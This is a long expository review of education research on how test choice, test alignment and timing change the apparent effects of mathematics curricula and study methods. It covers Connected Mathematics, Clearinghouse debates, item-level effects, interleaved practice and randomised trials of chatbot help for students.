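Both results are less certain than they appear from their p-values. Cai and colleagues left classrooms out of the final model because differences between classrooms accounted for only about 9% of the variation in growth on open-ended tasks and 4% on computation. But with about 27 pupils per class, even these small shares widen the margin of error. A standard rough correction multiplies it by √(1 + 26 × share), which is about 1.8 for open-ended tasks and 1.4 for computation. After this correction, the lead on open-ended tasks only just reaches the usual threshold for significance, and the deficit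 on computation falls short of it. So the evidence that CMP helped with open-ended problems is stronger than the evidence that it harmed computation.

The difference in translation may come more from lessons than from textbooks. When Cai and colleagues compared classes with the same emphasis on concepts and procedures, CMP's advantage on translation items was no longer significant.

They also reported that African American pupils, 64% of the sample, gained more in symbol manipulation under traditional curricula. On computation, these pupils' estimated growth was 21.7 points a year in traditional classes and 17.4 in CMP classes. But the model applies the same 4.3-point curriculum difference to every pupil, so these figures cannot show that CMP suited African American pupils less well than others. Testing that would require a term that lets the curriculum's effect vary with ethnicity. Within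 CMP classes, African American pupils improved more slowly than their classmates on both computation and equation solving. On computation, however, they also improved more slowly in the sample as a whole, so CMP may not be the reason.

The project later followed about 1,000 of the pupils into high schools where former CMP pupils shared classes with others. According to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the former CMP pupils did significantly better on the state's tenth-grade test. The LieCal researchers did not write that test, so their choice of tasks is less likely to explain CMP's advantage.

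### Why other studies of Connected Mathematics disagree

An older study by Ridgway and colleagues found a clearer reversal. It used the Balanced Assessment, a test built around extended problems, and the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a conventional standardised test. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that rates education research, reports in *Student Attainment in Connected Mathematics Curriculum* (2004) that CMP pupils were significantly ahead on the Balanced Assessment in grades 6, 7 and 8. On the Iowa Test they were significantly behind in grade 6 and not significantly different in grades 7 and 8, so the result reversed only in grade 6. The researchers treated pupils as independent even though whole classes or schools used each curriculum, which makes chance differences look more reliable than they are. The Clearinghouse now files this study and LieCal under a single outcome,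 "General Mathematics Achievement", on its page *Connected Mathematics Project (CMP)*.

Not every study with two tests showed a trade-off. The National Academies Press review describes a study in which Ben-Chaim and colleagues gave problems on rates and density to eight CMP classes and six comparison classes in grade 7. Among CMP pupils, 53% gave correct answers with supporting work, compared with 28% of the others. On standardised tests, the CMP pupils began the year slightly behind and finished it ahead.

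The Regional Educational Laboratory Mid-Atlantic ran the trial with the strongest design, randomly assigning schools to the second edition, CMP2, or to their usual curriculum. The Institute of Education Sciences' *The Effects of Connected Mathematics 2 on Math Achievement in Grade 6* reports that researchers collected pupil data only in the second year, when teachers knew the materials. They measured achievement with one standardised test, the TerraNova. The trial included 36 CMP2 schools and 34 others, and 5,677 pupils have TerraNova scores. The National Science Foundation's *Effects of the Connected Mathematics Project 2 on the Mathematics Achievement* reports that CMP2 pupils did no better than the rest in achievement or in engagement with mathematics.

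This result is consistent with LieCal, where CMP's advantage was on open-ended tasks and translation. The trial had no separate open-ended test, and it measured sixth-graders after only one year of CMP2. In LieCal, CMP's lead on open-ended tasks grew by less than 0.07 SD a year, and a trial of 70 schools could easily miss a difference of that size even with a separate open-ended test.

The difference in tests does not explain everything, however. *Connected Mathematics, 2nd Edition* (Banilower, 2010) reports a three-year comparison of 26 CMP2 schools with 26 similar schools that used conventional textbooks. The curriculum's developer paid for the study, and schools had again chosen their own curricula. Pupils took their state's mathematics test and the Balanced Assessment in Mathematics, which focuses on higher-order thinking. The groups did not differ significantly on the Balanced Assessment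 in any year, although it should have shown an advantage for CMP2 if the curriculum's strength lay in understanding. On the state tests, CMP2 pupils had an advantage of about 0.04 SD a year in one analysis. Another analysis, which had more pupils but no information about their teachers, showed no difference.

One possible reason is that the Balanced Assessment was too hard or mattered too little to pupils. Average scores in grade 8 were about 9 out of 40, in the lowest performance band, and pupils knew that the test did not count towards their grades. If many pupils barely try, the scores of both groups bunch near the bottom. The curriculum's developers had also added more practice with concepts and procedures to the second edition. That could have narrowed any gap in skill, but it does not obviously explain why the lead in understanding disappeared.

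Poor implementation is a weaker explanation in this case. In each grade, at least 40% of CMP2 classes had a teacher with more than 35 hours of training on the materials, while at most 4% of comparison classes did. Banilower also found that, among classes that followed their textbook closely, students using the two curricula made similar progress on each test.

Stancavage and Blankenship, in *Sensitivity of NAEP to the Effects of Reform-Based Teaching and Learning*, cast further doubt on the idea that conventional tests overlook what reform curricula teach. They gave pupils in grades 7 and 8 both the Balanced Assessment and the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main US survey of achievement, at the start and end of a school year. The two tests detected gains equally well in CMP classrooms, and NAEP detected them better in algebra classes at the same schools. NAEP does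 not represent every standardised test, but the result means that researchers would have to look at a test's items, not just whether it is standardised, to explain why a trial showed no effect.

Taken together, the CMP studies indicate that the first edition probably helped pupils with open-ended problems and may have made some of them slightly worse at computation. There is no good evidence that the second edition had either effect.

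### Gains on one test only

According to Cai and colleagues, middle-school pupils in field tests of reform curricula usually did at least as well as other pupils on standardised tests of computation and procedures, and better on tests designed to measure understanding and problem solving. If the two groups really are equal in skill, no weighting of skill against understanding can put the reform pupils behind, and the choice of test affects only whether a study detects their gain.

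A finding of "no significant difference" can hide a small real difference. Suppose curriculum A is really 0.05 standard deviations behind on skills, and the study's margin of error is 0.15 standard deviations either way. The researchers will usually report no difference in skills, so if A is ahead on understanding, it will seem to have improved understanding with no loss of skills. A margin of error around each result would show readers how large a loss the study could have missed.

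Gains that appear on one test but not another also depend heavily on what each group had studied. According to the National Academies Press review, pupils in University of Chicago School Mathematics Project (UCSMP) courses got 43.1% of the items right on a standard geometry test, and comparison pupils got 42.7%. On a geometry test that the evaluators wrote, the scores were 51.2% and 36.6%. The evaluators considered the standard test unbalanced, and their test included transformations and real-world applications that the standard test lacked.

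To check whether their test was unfair, the evaluators asked teachers which topics they had covered. When they counted only the items that each group's teachers had taught, the gap in geometry barely changed, at 54.5% against 40.8%. In advanced algebra, UCSMP pupils led by 56.1% to 42.0% on the whole test but by only 56.1% to 50.0% on items taught in both courses, so more than half of their lead came from the choice of topics. The evaluators could not make the same comparison in geometry, because only five items were on topics that every teacher had taught.

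A curriculum's reputation does not always predict which kind of test its pupils will do better on. In a study by Abrams of nine algebra teachers and 300 ninth-graders, which the same review describes, pupils with a traditional textbook outscored pupils with Saxon textbooks on skills and problem solving, even though Saxon is known for constant practice, which might be expected to help most with routine skills. The two groups did not differ on understanding and applications. Abrams noted that teachers had adapted the materials freely, sometimes against the publisher's advice.

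An average effect of zero on a conventional test can be a good or a bad result for a reform curriculum. The Best Evidence Encyclopedia (2008), a review of mathematics programmes, calculated an average effect size of 0.00 for NSF-supported textbooks across 26 studies. The reviewers pointed out that these textbooks also teach content that traditional ones leave out and that the tests did not measure. If pupils learned that content, they did so without scoring lower on average on the conventional tests, but if they did not, changing textbooks brought no benefit.

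### Four curricula and a single test

Random assignment does not help with this problem, as a large federal trial shows. *Study Gives Edge to 2 Math Programs* (Viadero, 2009) reports the first results of the trial, which randomly assigned one of four curricula to each of 39 elementary schools in four states and included 1,309 first-graders. Investigations was the most student-centred curriculum. Saxon used scripted, explicit teaching of procedures, Math Expressions combined direct teaching with an emphasis on pupils' reasoning, and Scott Foresman-Addison Wesley was a basic-skills programme with varied materials.

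The researchers measured achievement with the mathematics test from the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study. Each child took the test individually, and the difficulty of the questions adapted to the child's answers. By the end of the year, pupils in Saxon and Math Expressions classes were 9 to 12 percentile points ahead of the others. That difference would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, a gain of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 SD.

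Randomisation makes it unlikely that Saxon schools started with stronger pupils, but it does not show which part of the programme made the difference. Saxon teachers reported spending about an hour a week more on mathematics than the others. Mathematics coaches were available to 86% of Math Expressions teachers and 78% of Saxon teachers, but to only 53% of those using Investigations, which one outside analyst considered the hardest of the four to teach.

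A single overall score also doesn't show what the pupils had learned. Saxon and Math Expressions taught in different ways, but their pupils had similar scores. The two groups may have known much the same mathematics, or Saxon pupils may have been quicker at sums and Math Expressions pupils better at explaining them. Investigations pupils, who scored lower overall, might have scored either higher or lower than the others on a separate test of explanation. *Achievement Effects of Four Early Elementary School Math Curricula*, a summary from the publisher HMH, describes the second stage of the trial, which expanded to 110 schools and included second grade. The additional schools made the estimates more precise, but the researchers kept the same test.

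## Tests made by the researchers and tests made by others

Researchers who evaluate a new programme often write the test themselves, as the UCSMP evaluators did for geometry. According to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Making Common Measures More Common*, existing tests may not cover what a programme tries to teach, or may miss small changes in knowledge. But a test written for one programme can favour the pupils who took part in it.

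Alignment is the match between a test and what pupils have studied. Every fair exam has some, since a French class should be tested on French. Alignment distorts a comparison between two groups when the test matches what only one of them studied.

Slavin and Madden (2011), in *Measures Inherent to Treatments in Program Effectiveness Reviews*, illustrate this with an imaginary study of Latin. Pupils who take Latin finish 2.0 SD ahead of pupils who do not on a Latin test, and level with them on a test of English vocabulary. A reviewer who averaged the two results would credit Latin lessons with a gain of 1.0 SD, although the Latin pupils know no more English words than the others. Their lead on the Latin test shows only that people who study Latin learn some, which is not an argument for putting Latin in the curriculum, whereas a gain in English vocabulary would have been one.

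### Sorting the tests

Slavin and Madden call a test treatment-inherent if it covers content that only the treated group studied, and treatment-independent if both groups studied its content. They sort tests by four rules from the Best Evidence Encyclopedia:

1. If only the treated group studied a skill or concept, every test of it is treatment-inherent.
2. Otherwise, standardised tests, and any others that neither the programme's developer nor the experimenter wrote, are treatment-independent.
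3. A test by the developer or experimenter is treatment-independent if the groups studied the same content and differed only in how teachers taught it. If the content differed, the test is treatment-inherent.
4. If only the treated group had extensive practice with an unusual answer format, tests in that format are treatment-inherent.

Rule 1 overrides rule 2. For example, if a school teaches algebra to sixth-graders and compares them with sixth-graders elsewhere who have not started it, even a well-known standardised algebra test is treatment-inherent.

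The rules address only unfair advantages for the treated class. A standardised test full of long division would still count as treatment-independent even if the comparison class had spent the year on long division and the treated class had not.

Slavin and Madden applied the rules to studies that the What Works Clearinghouse had accepted by February 2008 for its reviews of beginning reading and of elementary and middle school mathematics. They took every study with at least one treatment-inherent test, seven in mathematics and ten in reading, and used the effect sizes the Clearinghouse had calculated. In mathematics, the mean effect size was +0.45 on treatment-inherent tests and −0.03 on treatment-independent ones. In reading, the means were +0.51 and +0.06.

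Five of the mathematics studies used both kinds of test, and in three of them the two kinds gave opposite results. Where a study had several tests of one kind, the table shows their average result.

| Programme and study | Treatment-inherent tests | Treatment-independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Connected Mathematics (Ridgway and colleagues) | +0.27 | −0.20 |
| UCSMP Algebra (Peters) | +0.28 | −0.13 |
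| UCSMP Transition Mathematics (Hedges and colleagues) | +0.29 | +0.15 |
| UCSMP Transition Mathematics (Thompson and colleagues, 2005) | +0.32 | −0.26 |
| UCSMP Algebra (Thompson and colleagues, 2006) | +0.84 | +0.12 |

Four of the five studies evaluated textbooks from the same project, so the averages are limited evidence about mathematics programmes in general. Slavin and Madden give no margins of error, and some of the small negative effects may be due to chance. The gap between the columns is harder to dismiss, because it has the same sign in all five studies.

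### One test and two comparison groups

Daisy Quest is a computer program that teaches phonemic awareness, the ability to pick out the separate sounds in a spoken word. Mitchell and Fox tested it in 2001 on children in kindergarten and first grade. One group used Daisy Quest, another learned the same content from a teacher without computers, and a third used mathematics and drawing software and had no lessons in phonemic awareness.

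All three groups took the same tests, which were specific to the Daisy Quest content. The Daisy Quest children scored 0.85 SD higher than the children who used drawing software and 0.46 SD lower than the children taught by the teacher. By Slavin and Madden's rules, the tests were treatment-inherent in the comparison with the drawing group, because that group had not studied the content, and treatment-independent in the comparison with the teacher's group, because that group had. A test's alignment with the treatment therefore depends on what the comparison group studied as well as on the test itself.

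A school with no lessons in phonemic awareness can learn from the +0.85 that the software is a good deal better than nothing. The −0.46 is more relevant to a school whose teachers already give such lessons, because it suggests that pupils would do worse if the software replaced those lessons. If the spread of scores was similar in all three groups, the teacher's pupils were about 1.3 SD ahead of the children who had no lessons.

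The −0.46 also lowers Slavin and Madden's average for treatment-independent tests in reading, which is +0.06 across all six results and +0.17 without the −0.46. Leaving that result out gives a fairer estimate of how much the choice of test matters in reading, because it reflects a change of comparison group and not a change of test. The gap is then 0.34 SD, which is still large by the standards of education research.

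### Two complaints about the What Works Clearinghouse

The Clearinghouse averaged results from researchers' own tests together with results from tests made by others. In *The What Works Clearinghouse*, Slavin (2007) argued that this allowed weak studies to earn high ratings. Saxon Math was the only middle school mathematics programme with the top rating at the time. The randomised study that qualified it involved 46 pupils of one teacher, and its only outcome measure was a test that the study's author had written to match the Saxon course. In four other studies with conventional tests, the median effect was +0.06, and two favoured the comparison group. Daisy Quest also received the top rating, and Slavin complained that the Clearinghouse had ignored the comparison with the teacher.

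Slavin and Madden want reviews to exclude treatment-inherent tests, or at least to report them separately. Otherwise, they warn, developers who care about their ratings will commission studies that use mainly such tests.

Alan Schoenfeld, a specialist in mathematics education, had criticised the Clearinghouse on nearly opposite grounds. Schoenfeld (2006), in *What Doesn't Work*, argued that reviewers need to examine the content of every test, including the standardised ones, because a standard test can miss what a new curriculum teaches. He explained elsewhere why standard tests tend to be narrow. In *Issues and Tensions in the Assessment of Mathematical Proficiency* (Schoenfeld, 2007), he pointed out that publishers need tests that are cheap to mark and consistent enough to defend in court. Machines can mark routine exercises cheaply and consistently, but proofs and explanations need human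 markers, who are expensive and sometimes disagree. (He was writing about the tests of the time.)

Standard tests can also become aligned with teaching, because teachers adapt their lessons to them. Schoenfeld cites a 1991 study by Roberta Flexer, who compared pupils in a district with a high-stakes test at the end of the year with similar pupils in a district without one. When the problem 87 − 24 appeared in columns, as on the high-stakes test, 83% of pupils in the high-stakes district got it right, against 77% in the other district. When the same problem appeared as "subtract 24 from 87", the high-stakes district did worse, with 66% against 73%.

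Schoenfeld concluded that drilling had produced an illusion of competence. Flexer did not assign the districts at random, and some pupils may have understood subtraction but stumbled over which number to write on top. Either way, a reviewer who followed rule 2 would have treated the standardised test as neutral, although one district had spent the year practising for it. (AI developers can likewise train a model towards a benchmark that somebody else wrote.)

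The two complaints lead to different decisions about the same study. For Connected Mathematics, Slavin and Madden would keep the −0.20 from the Iowa Test and set aside the +0.27 from the Balanced Assessment. A reviewer who took Schoenfeld's advice would first check how much problem solving each test contains, and might trust the +0.27 more. The average of the two is about +0.04, which looks like no effect, and a school could not work out either result from it.

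Rule 1 causes particular trouble for tests of understanding. Suppose two classes learn subtraction, but only one discusses why regrouping works. Rule 1 makes any test of that idea treatment-inherent, so a review that excluded such tests would judge both classes on column arithmetic alone. Slavin and Madden answer that experiments can rarely show whether new content is worth teaching, and that reformers have to argue for it on other grounds, such as what other countries teach or how the subject has developed. That argument is persuasive for Latin but less so for regrouping, because most people would say that both classes were supposed to understand subtraction.

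The Clearinghouse's response to Schoenfeld, by Rebecca Herman and colleagues, appeared in the same issue of *Educational Researcher*. According to Slavin and Madden, Herman's team and other leaders of the Clearinghouse argued that alignment is a matter of degree and that nobody can draw a clear line between tests that are too closely aligned and the rest. Slavin and Madden replied that their rules are usually easy to apply. But they don't report how often two reviewers, working separately, sorted a test the same way, which would be the best evidence on this question.

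Mark Dynarski answered Slavin for the Clearinghouse in *On the What Works Clearinghouse* (2008), a letter to the newspaper *Education Week*. He wrote that subjects as different as preschool literacy and dropout prevention need somewhat different review rules. He objected to Slavin's proposal to leave out programmes shorter than 12 weeks, arguing that educators can decide for themselves which programmes interest them. He also noted that Slavin's changes would probably benefit Slavin's own programme, Success for All. The warning about motive is reasonable, but the letter contains no defence of the tests behind the Saxon and Daisy Quest ratings.

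The Clearinghouse's written standards now address part of Slavin's complaint. Version 5.0 of the What Works Clearinghouse handbook, from 2022, bars "overaligned" tests, which give one group an unfair advantage. In some subject areas, reviewers also examine whether the test is independent of the study's authors and the programme's developers. A study with no acceptable test fails the review. However, Slavin and Madden report that the Clearinghouse already excluded overaligned tests in theory in 2008, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how reviewers apply it. The handbook also requires face validity, which means that a test must appear to measure what it claims to measure, but this is a lighter check than the one Schoenfeld wanted.

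### Larger samples and a smaller gap

Later studies with far more data confirmed the gap. In HuffPost, Slavin reported Marta Pellegrini's analysis of every reading and mathematics study the Clearinghouse had accepted. The average effect was +0.52 on tests made by researchers or developers and +0.19 on independent tests.

In *Making Sense of Effect Sizes*, Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) also used the Clearinghouse's data, but controlled for study quality and programme characteristics. According to the research digest EdCentral, their sample included 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes. Effects were again larger on tests whose makers might have a stake in the programme, by 0.24 to 0.32 SD within the same study. Differences in study quality, the kinds of pupils, or how well schools carried out the programmes did not explain this gap.

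Wolf and Harbatkin concluded that the two kinds of test measure constructs that overlap only minimally. Random error is unlikely to explain such a weak relationship, because the tests in the Clearinghouse's data had an average reliability of 0.845, and correcting for this unreliability raises a correlation by only about 18%.

Wolf and Harbatkin sorted tests by who wrote them, whereas Slavin and Madden mainly asked what each group had studied. The two methods often but not always agree. A standardised algebra test is independent in Wolf and Harbatkin's sense even if only one group has studied algebra, and a researcher's own test is treatment-independent in Slavin and Madden's sense if both groups studied the same content.

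The newest estimate comes from Gilbert and Soland (2026), *Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes*, which analysed 54 effects from 32 randomised trials with data on pupils' answers to individual items. The average effect was 0.10 SD on independent tests and 0.14 SD higher on tests made by researchers, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.22 for the difference. This difference is much smaller than the gaps Slavin and Madden found, which were 0.48 in mathematics and 0.45 in reading.

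Much of the discrepancy probably comes from how the two teams chose and sorted their studies. Slavin and Madden included only studies with a treatment-inherent test. Gilbert and Soland counted every test that researchers had written for a trial, including general mathematics tests in countries such as India and Ghana, where both groups presumably studied ordinary school mathematics. When they could not tell where a test came from, they assumed that researchers had written it. Both decisions add less closely aligned tests to the researcher-made group, which narrows the gap.

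The trials were also much larger, averaging several thousand pupils, while the Daisy Quest studies that Slavin criticised had between 27 and 69 children each. Small studies produce more extreme results by chance, and researchers may be more likely to publish the favourable ones. Most of Gilbert and Soland's comparisons are between different trials, so the gap between the two kinds of test would look too small if the stronger programme used an independent test, and too large if it used a researcher's test.

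Their correction for measurement error cannot explain the smaller gap. It widens the gap, because it enlarges effects more on less reliable tests, and the researchers' tests were less reliable on average (0.75, against 0.87 for tests made by others).

The estimate is also unstable. Gilbert and Soland found a gap of 0.24 SD in an earlier version of the paper, which used 45 effects from 30 studies.

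### Looking at one item at a time

The same average effect can come from pupils improving across a whole subject or mainly on a few questions that resemble the programme's workbook. To find out which, researchers estimate the effect on each question separately by comparing how often each group gets it right.

Gilbert and Soland describe work by Ahmed and colleagues, who examined the individual items in 15 education trials. In one trial, removing a single item reduced the estimated effect by 40%.

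Item effects also vary by chance. With 400 pupils in each group, the estimated gain on an item that about half of them get right has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a gain of 2 points on one item and 6 on another means little. Researchers therefore use a statistical model to separate real differences between items from noise. In a simple version,

log-odds of a correct answer = pupil's ability + item's easiness + T × (β + ζ)

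where T is 1 for pupils in the programme and 0 for the others, β is the average effect of the programme, and ζ is the amount by which its effect on one particular item differs from that average. If the programme improves the construct and nothing else, ζ is zero for every item. The larger the SD of ζ across items, the more the result depends on which items the test happens to contain.

Researchers then have to read the unusual items, and the explanation is not always obvious. In a first-grade literacy trial with a 24-word vocabulary test, the average effect was about 0.5 SD, but the effect on the word "settle" was more than 3 SD. Without that word, the average would be roughly 0.4 SD. According to the researchers, the programme did not teach "settle" directly, which makes drilling by teachers a less likely explanation.

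Halpin and Gilbert provide a formal test that compares the plain average effect with an estimate that is robust to unusual items. If the two differ by more than chance would allow, part of the gain will probably not carry over to other tests. Halpin and Gilbert suggest that researchers tend to choose items sensitive to their own programme, deliberately or not. In a set of trials, the statistic from their test accounted for part of the gap between researchers' tests and independent ones.

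The method cannot detect alignment that affects every item equally. On the Latin test, pupils who had studied Latin might do much better on all the questions, so no item would stand out and the two estimates would agree. Similar gains on every item are therefore good evidence that a result does not depend on one odd question, but weak evidence that it would hold on a test made by someone else.

This blind spot may explain why Gilbert and Soland could account for so little of the gap. Item effects varied more on the researchers' tests (average SD 0.20) than on independent tests (0.10), and tests with more variation showed larger average effects. But adjusting for this variation reduced the gap only from 0.14 to 0.12 SD. The 95% interval for the remaining gap runs from 0.05 to 0.19, so even that small reduction is uncertain. In the earlier version of the paper, adjusting for two item characteristics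 together reduced the gap from 0.24 to 0.15.

On the researchers' tests, the average effect was about 0.24 SD and the typical SD of item effects was 0.20. If item effects follow a bell curve, roughly one in nine new, comparable items would favour the comparison group. A test made up mostly of such items would reverse the result, but is unlikely to arise by accident.

The same problem arises in medical trials. In *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024) estimated separate effects for the 17 symptoms on a standard depression scale. The drugs tended to help most with the most common symptoms. The researchers inferred from the spread of the effects that other symptoms that could reasonably belong on such a scale might show anything from a large improvement to a moderate worsening.

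## Experiments in which the time of the test or the help allowed changes the winner

The ranking of two teaching or study methods can also reverse when the content of the test stays the same. In several randomised experiments, one method was ahead when learners took the test straight away or with help, and the other was ahead when they took it later or alone. The researchers compared the same learners, or groups formed at random, so differences between schools, which complicate most curriculum studies, cannot explain these reversals.

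Psychologists explain many of these reversals by separating performance from learning. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge observable during or just after practice, and learning as the relatively permanent changes that let people remember something and use it in new situations.

Assisted performance is what a person can do with notes, a tutor or a chatbot, and independent ability is what they can do without such help. If a pupil solves 82 − 47 with a chatbot and then solves 73 − 28 alone, the second answer is evidence of independent ability, but it doesn't show that she will still be able to subtract next month.

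### Rereading and self-testing

Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, compared two ways of studying a short text. In their first experiment, 120 undergraduates read two passages of about 260 words each, one on the sun and one on sea otters. They then reread one passage and wrote down everything they could remember of the other, without feedback. Forty students took the final recall test after five minutes, 40 after two days and 40 after a week.

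In the second experiment, 180 students worked on one passage for four periods, either reading it or recalling it in each period. In each of the three study conditions, 30 students took the final test after five minutes and another 30 took it after a week. The table shows the average share of the passage that students recalled.

| How students studied | 5 minutes | 2 days | 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
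| Experiment 1: read, then reread | 81% | 54% | 42% |
| Experiment 1: read, then recalled | 75% | 68% | 56% |
| Experiment 2: four periods of reading | 83% | – | 40% |
| Experiment 2: three of reading, one of recall | 78% | – | 56% |
| Experiment 2: one of reading, three of recall | 71% | – | 61% |

In both experiments, students who reread a passage scored higher after five minutes than students who practised recalling it, but lower on every later test. In the second experiment, students who only read went through the passage about 14 times, while those who recalled it three times had read it about three times. A week later, the students who only read remembered a third less than those who had recalled it three times.

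The students who tested themselves had practised the same task as the final test. This resembles the advantage that a researcher's own test can give to a programme. Roediger and Karpicke accept that the match probably helped. But the match was just as close on the test after five minutes, when these students scored lower, so it cannot explain the reversal by itself. Kang, McDermott and Roediger later found that practice with short-answer questions helped more than practice with multiple-choice questions, even when the final test was multiple-choice.

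### Blocked and mixed practice

In 2007, Rohrer and Taylor published an experiment in which college students learned to calculate the volumes of four unusual solids. One group practised in blocks, doing four problems on one solid before moving to the next, and the other did the problems in mixed order. During practice, the blocked group got 89% right and the mixed group 60%. On new problems a week later, the blocked group got 20% right and the mixed group 63%, as Bjork and Bjork (2011) report in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*.

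The formulas suggest why. All four have the form

volume = k × π × r² × h

where r and h are two lengths marked on the solid, and k is 1/2 for the wedge, 2/3 for the spherical cone, 4/3 for the spheroid and 7/3 for the half cone. A student working through a block needs only one value of k at a time and can put in the new lengths without thinking about the shape. On a mixed test, she also has to remember which k belongs to which solid. Blocked practice therefore measures whether students can carry out a formula they have just been using, and leaves out whether they can choose the right one.

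This also means that the blocked group had an easier task during practice. A 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan dealt with this problem. Participants learned three arm movements, each knocking over three small barriers in a set sequence, and practised each movement 18 times in either blocked or random order. The blocked group was faster during practice. Ten days later, the researchers tested some people from each group in blocked order and others in random order. Bjork and Bjork report that the people who had practised in random order did far better on the random test and very slightly better even on the blocked one. The blocked group had been faster during practice because the blocked format was easier.

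An experiment with four formulas is a narrow basis for advice to schools, but a much larger trial supports its result on the delayed test. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, Rohrer, Dedrick and colleagues (2020) gave 787 seventh-graders in 54 classes either mixed or blocked assignments over four months. Both groups then did a mixed review. On an unannounced test a month later, the classes with mixed assignments scored 61% and the others 38%, a difference of 0.83 SD.

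### Mathematics practice with a chatbot

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) reports a trial of AI help at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. About 50 classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

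The classes differed only in the help available during practice. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. A second set of classes could also use GPT Base, a chat program similar to ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third set could use GPT Tutor, the same program instructed to give hints but not full answers, and supplied with solutions and common mistakes from teachers. The school assigns pupils to its ordinary classes at random, so the three groups should have been similar at the start.

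The table gives average scores as a percentage of the available marks. The score for each of the two AI groups is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the program.

| Help during practice | Pupils | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 320 | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 242 | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 277 | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with GPT Base scored higher than the control group in practice but lower in the exam. Their exam deficit was 5.4 points (95% interval about 1 to 10), or 17% of the control group's average. The ranking did not reverse for GPT Tutor, but its 36-point lead in practice disappeared in the exam. Given the margin of error, any real benefit of GPT Tutor to exam scores was probably no more than about 2 points.

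Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from. GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time when asked, so it may have taught pupils wrong methods, but Bastani and colleagues found little sign of this. GPT Base's errors of logic lowered pupils' practice scores but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam problems, which suggests that pupils copied the answers without learning much from them, right or wrong. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. That would probably raise the practice scores of pupils who copy, but it is hard to see why it would raise their exam scores.

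The exam came directly after practice, so the trial measured how well students worked without help, not how much they remembered long term. It covered only four lessons per class, about 15% of the term's mathematics, though that is much more than a pair of short passages.

### Later trials of AI help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in randomised trials with 1,222 participants. AI help improved their results on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, but when they then had to work without it, they did worse and gave up more often. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a non-experimental study of a commercial mathematics platform, calls the result in Turkey an "assist-versus-test reversal".

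Other trials found that students learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half of the computer rooms allowed AI. On a test taken without help straight afterwards, students from those rooms scored 7.2 points higher than the others (0.28 SD). A week later they were 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), though a gap that large could fairly easily arise by chance (p = .068).

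The immediate result may be too high, because students in the AI rooms broke the rules more often during the first test. Excluding the students who admitted this reduces the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later. The essays did not reverse the comparison either. The AI group's essays were better by 0.34 SD with AI and by 0.24 SD a week later without it.

The results may differ from Turkey's partly because students used the program differently. Pupils with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, while the undergraduates mostly asked for explanations. The undergraduates who had AI do the work for them wrote essays 1.50 SD better than the control group's at first, and 0.14 SD worse a week later. They were only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, and they had chosen to work that way, so this reversal is weak evidence by itself.

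Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign learners to be steered towards one way of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, including the Turkish trial. In four of them, learners steered towards hints, explanations or taking notes scored 0.13 to 0.78 SD higher on later tests. In the other two, steering made no clear difference.

Two trials of tutoring products also had encouraging results. One of them, *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), compared the AI platform Medly with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. The Medly group scored 0.33 SD higher on a post-test. However, 33% of the control group and 28% of the Medly group never took that test, so the estimate could be too high or too low if different kinds of pupils dropped out of each group.

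In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025) tested an AI tutor on 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics after help from the AI tutor and 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. This result compares two kinds of tutoring, so it cannot show whether pupils would have learned more without tutoring.

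### Practice scores as a measure of learning

A critic could say that none of this is a failure of measurement. Practice scores measure how practice is going, exam scores measure what people have learned, and nobody claimed that the two measure the same construct. If so, a reversal between them is not surprising.

Learners can misjudge which way of studying helps them more. In the second experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, students rated from 1 to 7 how well they would remember a passage in a week. Those who had only read it gave the highest average rating, 4.8, but remembered the least, while those who had recalled it three times gave the lowest, 4.0, and remembered the most. Bjork and Bjork describe an experiment in which people learned to recognise the styles of 12 painters. Most did better on painters whose work they had seen in mixed order, but most believed that seeing one painter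 at a time had helped them more.

Pupils in the Turkish trial made similar mistakes. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam. Among the American undergraduates, those in the AI group judged more accurately. They thought AI had raised their scores by 3.0 points, close to the estimated 3.9, while students in the control group guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25.5.

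Teachers and employers also use practice results. Most mathematics textbooks set practice in blocks, which makes pupils look competent sooner. Baddeley and Longman studied how the British postal service should train its staff to type postcodes. They found that staff learned better with shorter daily sessions but needed more days, so a manager who counted days would have chosen the worse method.

The school in Turkey counted both practice and exam scores towards pupils' grades. By the weighting formula used earlier, pupils with GPT Base would get higher grades than the control group if practice made up more than 5.4 ÷ (5.4 + 13.7), or about 28%, of the grade. With equal weights, they would be about 4 points ahead, despite doing worse without help.

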